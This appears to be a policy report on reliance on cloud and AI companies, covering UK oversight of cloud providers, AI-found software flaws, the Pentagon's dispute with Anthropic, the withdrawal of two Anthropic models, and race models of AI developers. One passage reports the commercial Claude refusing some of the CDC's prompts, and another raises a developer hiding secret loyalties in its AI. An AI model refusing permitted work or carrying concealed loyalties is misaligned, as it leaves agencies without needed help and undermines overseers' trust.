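Four months before the outage, Britain began supervising the largest cloud providers directly, but only for their services to the financial sector. According to HM Treasury (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few providers could threaten financial stability without direct oversight. A 2023 law then allowed the Treasury to designate suppliers as "critical third parties". The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

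Until then, a regulator worried about a bank's cloud provider had to put pressure on the bank. Now the Bank of England and two other financial regulators can demand information directly from the provider, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for it. Providers must manage the risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers, including designated ones, and for planning for failures.

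The regime's first test came on 20 October, when a power problem at one Google Cloud site in London disrupted banks, courts and websites. The app and cards of Revolut, an online bank, were still not fully working at five that afternoon. *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026) argues that the important question is whether regulators ask how a failure at one site reached so many banks, and what they then require. Three months was too short for the regime to have changed much, so the outage is poor evidence that it doesn't work.

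Its narrow scope is a clearer weakness. Microsoft was already a designated supplier when its email failed in November, but the designation covers only the services it provides to the financial sector. Hospitals and police forces benefit only if a repair made for banks also protects them. The European Union has designated 19 technology suppliers, according to Linklaters, but under a law that likewise deals with finance.

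The regime also only partly covers AI. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Google and Microsoft both supply AI models, but the first four designations included no company whose main business is building them.

### Security flaws that nobody has fixed

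AI has sped up the search for software flaws much more than their repair. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 that were marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% (217 of 5,083). The true figure may be higher, because the ledger may not yet show some repairs. Maintainers have also had little time to act on recent reports.

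An AI system can search many programs for flaws at once, but a maintainer has to confirm each report, write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. Many maintainers of widely used free software are volunteers. If 100 reports arrive each week and the maintainers can handle 20, the backlog grows by 80 a week, and a better search tool would only make it grow faster. Large companies can put more people and AI on the problem. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

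Most security flaws never lead to an attack. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 had been recorded by mid-November and that attackers exploited about 1.4% of them, much the same share as before. Because the total doubled, the number exploited also doubled, from roughly 700 to 1,400. Maintainers could fix those flaws first if they knew which ones attackers would choose.

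Anthropic decides where its AI looks for software flaws and whom to tell about them, but other organisations can do similar work, including Google with Big Sleep. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a competition that rewarded AI systems for repairing flaws as well as finding them. The organisers planted flaws for the 2025 final, and the systems found 54 and repaired 43. The finalists agreed to release their tools for anyone to use. Planted flaws are an easier test than real ones, and no maintainer had to approve the repairs, but the result suggests that whoever pays for the search can also ask for repairs. Without that condition, a firm gets credit for each flaw it finds and leaves most of the remaining work to others.

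### When help becomes harmful dependence

The table compares the cases, with Starlink and Microsoft's work in Ukraine on separate rows because they differ so much.

| What the firm supplied | Who else could have supplied it | Who decided | When interests diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink links in Ukraine | Nobody soon enough in 2022 | Musk and SpaceX; since 2026 Ukraine has also approved terminals | Musk refused coverage near Crimea; the cause of the losses in the south is disputed |
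| Microsoft's cyber defence in Ukraine | ESET, Amazon and others, at least in part | Microsoft and Ukraine's government | No known conflict |
| News on Meta's platforms in Canada | Broadcasters, news sites and phone alerts | Meta | Meta kept its block during the fires |
| Google's hurricane model | Public agencies, less accurately | The National Hurricane Center | No conflict so far |
| Microsoft 365 email | Other suppliers, but not on the day | Microsoft | Both sides wanted a quick repair |
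| Anthropic's reports of flaws | Google and others | Anthropic chose where to look; maintainers chose what to fix | Reports far outnumbered repairs |

Starlink was the most valuable help in these cases and also the most dangerous to depend on, because Ukraine had nothing to replace it with. How much a firm contributes is therefore a poor guide to whether relying on it is harmful. Better guides are what people could still do if the help stopped and whether anyone could overrule the decision to stop it. Without Google's model, the hurricane centre would publish a less accurate forecast, whereas Ukrainian commanders who lost Starlink had to drive to the front.

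Dependence can also be sensible at first and become harmful later. No reasonable government would have refused Starlink in February 2022 to protect its independence. But by 2026, after four years to find alternatives, Ukraine's army still relied heavily on the network. Ukraine did better with battlefield software. Bienvenue and colleagues describe how it accepted private companies' tools early in the war and then developed its own system, Delta, which began as a digital map and is now used by most of the army. But soldiers need a connection to use Delta, and Starlink often provides it.

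Founder control clearly mattered in the Crimea case, where Musk personally made the decision, but it explains much less elsewhere. Founders control both Google and Meta, yet only Meta kept its news block. Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, had by far the most widespread failure.

### Contracts, backup suppliers and public alternatives

Contracts are most useful against deliberate withdrawal. Andreichyn and Demediuk want suppliers of critical digital services to have the same duty to keep supplying as arms makers, with penalties for withdrawing during a military operation. The United States can also compel companies under its Defense Production Act. A country has less power to enforce such duties on a supplier based abroad, and penalties do not prevent accidents.

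Ordinary compensation is also small compared with the harm. Suppose a health ministry pays a cloud company $12 million a year under a contract that refunds half a month's fee after a day-long outage. The ministry gets $500,000 back, no matter how many operations its hospitals had to cancel. Neely observes that suppliers won't accept the risk of offering unlimited compensation.

A backup supplier protects against both accidents and deliberate withdrawal. Taylor Gese of the Future of Technology Institute, a European think tank, told Breese that leaving Microsoft and Amazon at once would be impossible, but that Britain could spread its critical services across a few more providers. A backup can cover only the essential services. Monzo, another online bank, has built a separate reserve system on a different cloud to handle essentials such as card payments and transfers, and says it costs about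 1% as much to run as the main system. An ambulance service could keep a simple backup program that records calls and shows which crews are free.

Backups can fail too. On 13 November 2026, an unintended link between the recovery system and the main databases of Workday, a business software company, caused an outage that affected more than 10,000 companies. Official assurances also need testing. After Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, Britain's tax authority indicated that it had designed most of its core systems to keep running through such an outage, according to PublicTechnology. But Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services* (2025) records that a minister named the tax authority as one of four government bodies that had experienced disruption.

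Governments can also build their own alternatives. France has developed La Suite, a set of open-source office tools for its public servants, partly so that one company's failure does not stop everyone's work. Roa Powell of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a London think tank, told Breese that Britain does not yet have a domestic product good enough to replace the American ones. Murray listed £3.5 billion of British investment in AI, AI hardware and quantum technology, but Powell thinks this focus neglects older problems in cloud computing. A reserve service would not need to be as good as a full replacement, since a basic public email system could carry urgent cancer referrals for a day without matching Outlook. But if the whole public sector moved to one national system, that system would become a new single point of failure.

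No ministry can afford a backup for every system. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes sorting an organisation's AI systems by how critical they are and how easily it could replace them, and planning in advance how to work without the ones that matter most. The same method would work for other software. For example, ambulance dispatch would rank well above staff newsletters.

Shelby also warns that AI can fail while still running. If a supplier changed the model that ranks emergency calls, the model might keep responding promptly while sending more ambulances to the wrong patients. Monitoring that checks only whether the service is running would miss this, so no one would know to switch to the backup. The ministry would also have to compare a sample of the model's decisions with those of experienced dispatchers.

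## Can governments still overrule AI companies?

If a cloud supplier won't restore ambulance dispatch before other services, the health ministry can ask parliament to change the law. A new law won't help if the supplier's owners already decide what parliament passes, and it could do harm if ministers use it against any company that annoys them. There is evidence on both dangers from the United States in 2025 and 2026. AI companies and their investors spent record sums to shape the rules, while President Trump's administration blacklisted one leading developer and later made it withdraw its two best models for almost three weeks.

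### What the companies wanted and what they spent

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta, an older technology company, spent $5.9 million by itself that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The AI companies wanted to limit regulation and influence the rules on data centres and the control of advanced models, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

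They spend far more on elections. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state AI laws (preemption). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. The network and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS. Outsiders can't trace all the money because one affiliated nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, as Citation Needed notes.

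Anthropic has paid for much of the opposition. The company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, back Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $44.4 million of election spending by groups that favour stricter rules and $27.9 million by Leading the Future's side. Another tracker puts the total at $79 million. About three-fifths of the money Gage counts supported more regulation, though some of it came from technology workers and teachers' unions. These election figures contradict an AI safety advocate who told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

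Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) objects to the AI industry's political spending on both sides of the regulation debate. AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections, and the Center argues that such sums drown out everyone else. Leading the Future's supporters argue that regulation tends to protect companies that are already large, which would make Anthropic's support for it partly self-interested. A voter who wanted strict rules and no AI money in politics had few well-funded groups to turn to.

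### What the money bought

Leading the Future has so far failed to get the law it most wants. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Congress has passed none of these proposals. In late November the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency can erase a state's law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

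Leading the Future's election results were no better. Its biggest fight was a June primary in New York, where it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, and the RAISE Act was already law. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered.

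An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu reports that 25 of the 28 candidates the network had backed won their primaries. That record is a poor measure of the network's influence, because groups like this put much of their money behind candidates who would win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI groups copied, won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive races.

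The defeats don't prove that the money was useless, because most of the losers were Republicans in an election where Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Money can also have an effect without winning elections. White thinks these groups' leverage comes largely from legislators' fear of them, and election results don't show when a legislator drops a bill to avoid a hostile campaign. The winners also can't claim that voters endorsed their views on AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's MAGA movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

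Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. The industry did better on details that few voters follow. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies lobbied against it, and the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December lowered the maximum to $1 million.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

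Anthropic, one of the AI companies trying to buy influence in Washington, was losing its largest customer there. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most reliable account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

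On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on the department's use of its products. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve the department without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat assumed Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second assumed it was essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside their military work.

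The courts have given each side part of what it wanted. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the department's designation. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against court interference in how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict. In August Lin, in San Francisco, struck down a parallel designation under a different law, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She ruled that the department may choose its suppliers but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. In September the Washington court upheld the remaining designation two to one, which keeps Anthropic out of military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive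 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed several such rulings since 2018.

The department's worry was reasonable after Ukraine's experience with Starlink. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in September, accepted that an overly restricted model might shut down and make a military operation fail. A smaller problem of this kind had already occurred in public health. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which leads the American response to epidemics, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. But in the first days of an outbreak, even a short delay could do harm.

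But Anthropic had less control over the military's use of Claude than SpaceX had over Starlink. SpaceX could decide where its terminals worked, whereas Lin found that Anthropic had no access to the military version of Claude once the department had installed it. The company couldn't see how soldiers used the model or switch it off, and its two restrictions existed only in the contract. It could still have refused to supply the next version.

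Neither side overruled the other on the original question. Anthropic kept its restrictions, and the department could avoid them by buying elsewhere. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over the military. His position would have been much weaker if Anthropic had been the only company able to supply what he needed. Even with the alternatives, his officials kept negotiating after the ban, telling the company "we are very close here".

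### Nineteen days without Mythos and Fable

The administration's next move went far beyond government contracts. After Anthropic announced in April that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking, officials began work on an executive order about such models. Trump delayed a first version, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The version he signed in June set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing and was close to what most of the industry wanted.

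On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so it had to withdraw both models worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners use Mythos again, according to Tech Policy Press. Both models returned on 1 July.

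The department acted through an "is informed" letter, which notifies an exporter that it needs a licence to deal with particular customers. Just Security explains that the government doesn't publish these letters and had used them before, but never against every foreigner in the world. The law was also a poor fit. American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but a model's answer doesn't exist until someone asks a question. An essay for the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the government's export office has said potential access alone doesn't count as an export. The department might have put the models on its list of controlled goods instead, but Trump's officials had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for them.

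The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, as summarised in Small Wars Journal, concludes that the government has enormous power over advanced AI and no coherent rules for using it. The R Street Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, says the directive amounts to the licensing system that the executive order had disclaimed, with even less process. The government's approach does have some justification. If a model really could help attackers break into hospitals, officials might have to act before anyone had written a proper rule, and publishing their reasons could show attackers what to try. That would justify a few days of secrecy followed by a review, but it is a weaker defence of a standard that remained unpublished after the emergency had passed.

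OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The company may have shared the government's concern or wanted to avoid an order like the one Anthropic received. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

Foreign governments had no part in this. If the health ministry had been using Fable 5 to rank emergency calls, it would have lost the model on 12 June, even though it had paid its bills, the company wanted to serve it and its own parliament had passed no law on the matter. Axios thought many customers would conclude that they shouldn't build their future on American AI. A contract with penalties would give little protection, because a supplier can't provide a service that its own government has forbidden.

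### The rules that exist

Three states have passed laws on frontier model safety, and the federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. The table shows which stages of crisis response each one serves.

| Rule | Main requirements | Stage served | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks; whistleblower protection; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Prevention, detection, learning | In force since January 2026 |
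| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | Prevention, detection | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers | Prevention, learning | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Government access to top models up to 30 days before release | Detection of dangerous abilities | Voluntary |
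| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal safety teams, outside auditors and minimum standards for internal controls | Prevention | Voluntary |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed up to the accord's first deadlines. They have until 31 December 2026 to form safety teams and hire outside auditors, and the minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The accord covers more of the industry than any one dispute could, and its auditors will start work a year before Illinois requires them. But missing a deadline would break a promise to the president rather than a law, so the consequences depend on how the president feels about the company.

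The state laws bind the companies, but the penalties are light. In New York, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would risk at most $1 million for a first violation, or 0.002% of its revenue. Publicity may deter it more than the fine. An incident report that regulators receive within three days could also help other developers check their own models for the same fault.

These rules would help officials learn that a model was dangerous or that something had gone wrong, but they do little in the middle of a crisis. They don't require a developer to keep serving hospitals, give officials the right to decide which customers come first, or require anyone to keep a backup. The Defense Production Act could fill part of that gap in the United States, but Hegseth only threatened to use it.

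Three proposals in Congress would go further, but none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and each would leave stronger state laws in place. Keeping those laws is a notable change for Trahan, who co-wrote the June draft that would have overridden them. Schiff's bill would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

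A law of this kind would give the June order a proper legal basis and set out the tests in advance. Outsiders currently can't tell what the tests are. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The Center for American Progress calls the framework secretive and "voluntary" in name only.

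### How Europe wrote its powers down

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes many of the same duties. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce these duties. The Commission can demand information, test a model and, if necessary, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times New York's maximum.

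The Commission can therefore do roughly what the Commerce Department did in June, but under a published law. The company normally has a right to respond before the Commission acts and can go to court afterwards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, writes that Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon could not happen in the same way in Europe, although the AI Act exempts systems used only for defence.

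Europe is in a weak position because most of the AI companies it regulates are foreign. The Commission can keep an American model out of the European market, but it can't make an American developer supply one or stop the US government from cutting off access. For a hospital that depends on a model, this lack of power matters more than how large a fine the Commission can impose.

### Who is in charge?

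Campaign Legal Center thinks AI companies are in control. It argues that an industry that dominates the debate about its own regulation tends to get the policies it paid for. The cut in New York's fines and the lack of any binding federal law are consistent with this view. But Leading the Future failed to win preemption despite the president's support, and an order took two of the industry's best products off the market overnight. Anthropic also spent most of 2026 suing the American government, which it would not have done if AI companies controlled that government.

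The government has less power over AI companies than the events of June suggest. The president and two departments did nearly all the overruling, while Congress passed nothing and a federal judge found much of what the Pentagon did illegal. The government has shown that it can stop an AI company, but it has not made one provide a service against its will, which a society may need most in a crisis. Even after the government banned Anthropic, officials were discussing with the company how they might use Mythos.

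Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, suggested a third possibility in a 2025 discussion published by the Harvard Kennedy School. He compared the United States with Russia, where a business needed a protector in the government or in organised crime, and the two were often hard to tell apart. In such a system, firms and the state merge into a network of favours that the public can't see or control. Julie Cohen, another participant, had already argued that technology owners want a state they can direct, but in Farrell's version the owners become dependent too.

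Several later events look like what he described. Companies gave millions to Trump's inauguration, the June letter was private, Lutnick chose which partners to exempt, and the accord is an understanding with the president. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute with Anthropic a warning shot, and they say power could become extreme if companies capture governments or if governments take control of AI by coercion. A merger between companies and government could be worse than either, because the people best placed to object would be partners in it.

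But it is far from complete. Anthropic criticised the president, sued his administration and won a good part of its case. Three states passed laws that the White House opposed or wanted to override, and the companies are divided. Farrell's description fits the executive branch's private dealings with AI developers quite well, but it fits the courts and the states badly. The most defensible answer is that the American government can still overrule AI companies, but has been doing so more by personal decision than by rule.

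The three readings imply different outcomes when two developers finish models that are equally good at hacking, but one developer is on friendly terms with the White House and the other is a public critic. If the companies dominate, both models will go on sale. If the state dominates, officials will restrict both. If companies and the state are merging, officials will restrict the critic's model and find reasons to exempt the other. The events of 2026 came close to this scenario, since Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request, but one model may have been more dangerous than the other. To settle that, outsiders would need to see the test results and the standard that officials applied, which the administration has declined to release.

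## Are AI dangers easier to manage with few developers or many?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department needed only one letter to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, because Anthropic made both. If twenty companies had sold equally capable models, officials would have needed twenty letters, and some would have gone to companies in countries that could ignore them. This favors having few developers, but Anthropic's customers lost both models on the same day, which is a reason to want many. People who disagree about the right number often fear different dangers, either a catastrophe that any one developer could cause or dependence on a developer that nobody can replace or overrule.

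### The case for few developers

A developer that spends an extra three months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. With fewer rivals, it has less to lose by waiting. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

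Having fewer developers also means fewer places from which a dangerous model could leak. Thieves need to succeed only once, because they can copy a stolen model indefinitely. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging Western countries' efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. A merged project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. It would also be a more valuable target, so it might attract more serious attacks, and a very large project could have as many staff and buildings to protect as several smaller ones. Limiting the number of leading developers may also delay the spread of a dangerous ability only by months if open-weight models stay as close behind the leading models as they are now.

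Agreement in an emergency should also be easier with fewer developers. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. Twenty companies would probably have taken much longer to agree.

Acting on the agreement was harder. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit and opposition from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to go public, though OpenAI said it would not do so that year. The White House accord that followed 17 days later sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

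### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

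Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se* to the team, so the cut gains it *εse*/*μ*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the races the team would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

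*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

If the right-hand side is more than 1, teams choose complete safety. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows results from their formulas with *e* set to 0.5. A team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when *μ* is 1, but skill largely decides the race when *μ* is 6.

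| What teams know | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 6 | Five teams, *μ* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. When every team's capability is public, the leading team takes risks if the second team is close behind, as it usually is when there are five teams.

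The model leaves out much that matters. In it, teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to one another, sign an agreement or submit to inspection. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which excludes the danger that several developers will build powerful AI and any of them might make a fatal mistake.

### What newer models add

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and making AI more capable. Going faster leaves less time to learn about safety. A catastrophe would destroy every company's value, but each company counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. A company therefore accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks, by at least

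*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is how much each month's delay reduces the value of future profits, *κ* is how much arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the market, and *π* is that prize's share of the industry's value. In Gan's main example, the threshold is 5.0 percentage points for two companies, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. Under a rule that bound every company, a reduction of only 0.25 points would be enough to justify the delay.

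The modelled risk of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. A common rule binding all three companies would lower the risk to 6%, a much larger reduction than removing one of them. But that rule would stretch an 18-month period of rapid progress to 69 months, which investors and governments might not accept. If the rule could add no more than a year, the risk would be 47%, only slightly lower than with two companies and no rule.

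These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the value of *κ* that makes three companies race at the speed in that scenario. If the starting risk is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The finding that more companies mean more risk has some independent support. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, conclude that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves money from safety to speed.

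Economists disagree about whether fear of a shared catastrophe would make rivals slow down voluntarily. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it would not in a winner-take-all race. Each company suffers the catastrophe whether it or a rival causes it, so the loss doesn't affect its decision about whether to go first.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result in a model of two firms that earn profits while developing AI and can speed up or pause at any time. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, racing forever is no longer in their interest, and the leader can do better by pausing until safety research catches up. Restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

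Armstrong and his co-authors found that information makes a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's result. But teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only take more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's restraint by showing restraint themselves. This model is more realistic for AI companies, which release systems often and watch their rivals closely, although they also keep some systems secret.

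An experiment with people gives some support to the idea that rivals copy each other's risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves increased a player's own chance of a setback. Raising the maximum chance from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In further analysis, players chose unsafe moves more often after their opponent had done so, and generally when they were behind. Every race had two players, so the experiment tests the pressure of a race but not the effect of adding competitors.

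### The case for many developers

Competing AI developers have the skill to find each other's mistakes and a reason to publicise them. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. A single developer would have no equally knowledgeable critic. Forethought adds that such a developer could more easily hide secret loyalties in its AI, and could keep its best systems to itself without losing customers to a competitor. Rivals may also try to outdo one another on safety if customers can tell which systems are safer.

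Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the Western developers would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It also thinks a merger might prompt China to speed up. But it describes the overall effect as very unclear. The essay *AI centralization and the one ring* sets out only the dangers of a single project, but accepts that high safety standards may be harder to maintain with many developers.

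Having many developers who judge risks independently helps people criticise a decision more than it helps them prevent one. If nine developers decide that a model is too dangerous to release, the tenth can still release a similar one. But with only one developer, nobody else may be able to show that it is wrong if it mistakenly decides that its model is safe.

### Two illustrations

The numbers in these two examples are invented to show how the answer depends on the danger.

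If ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A single careful developer with a 1% chance would be much safer. To match it, each of the ten would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.1%. But this advantage depends on the single developer being careful, since one with a 20% chance would be more dangerous than all ten together.

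**In the second illustration, the danger is loss of service.** A health ministry uses AI to rank emergency calls, and each supplier's service is down 1% of the time. With one supplier, the ministry has no service for nearly four days a year. With two independent suppliers, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. With ten, the chance that all are down at any given moment is one in a hundred billion billion. The second supplier brings nearly all the practical benefit, provided the ministry can switch to it quickly.

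A country can face both dangers at once. It might want very few companies to develop models that could help someone make a biological weapon, but at least two to supply models that rank emergency calls. Ranking calls doesn't require the most capable model, so a second supplier could use an older or smaller one without competing to build the most advanced models.

### Shared chips, clouds and training methods

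The second illustration depends on the suppliers failing independently. If a shared cause stops all of them with probability *q*, and each otherwise fails with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* fail is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*pⁿ*

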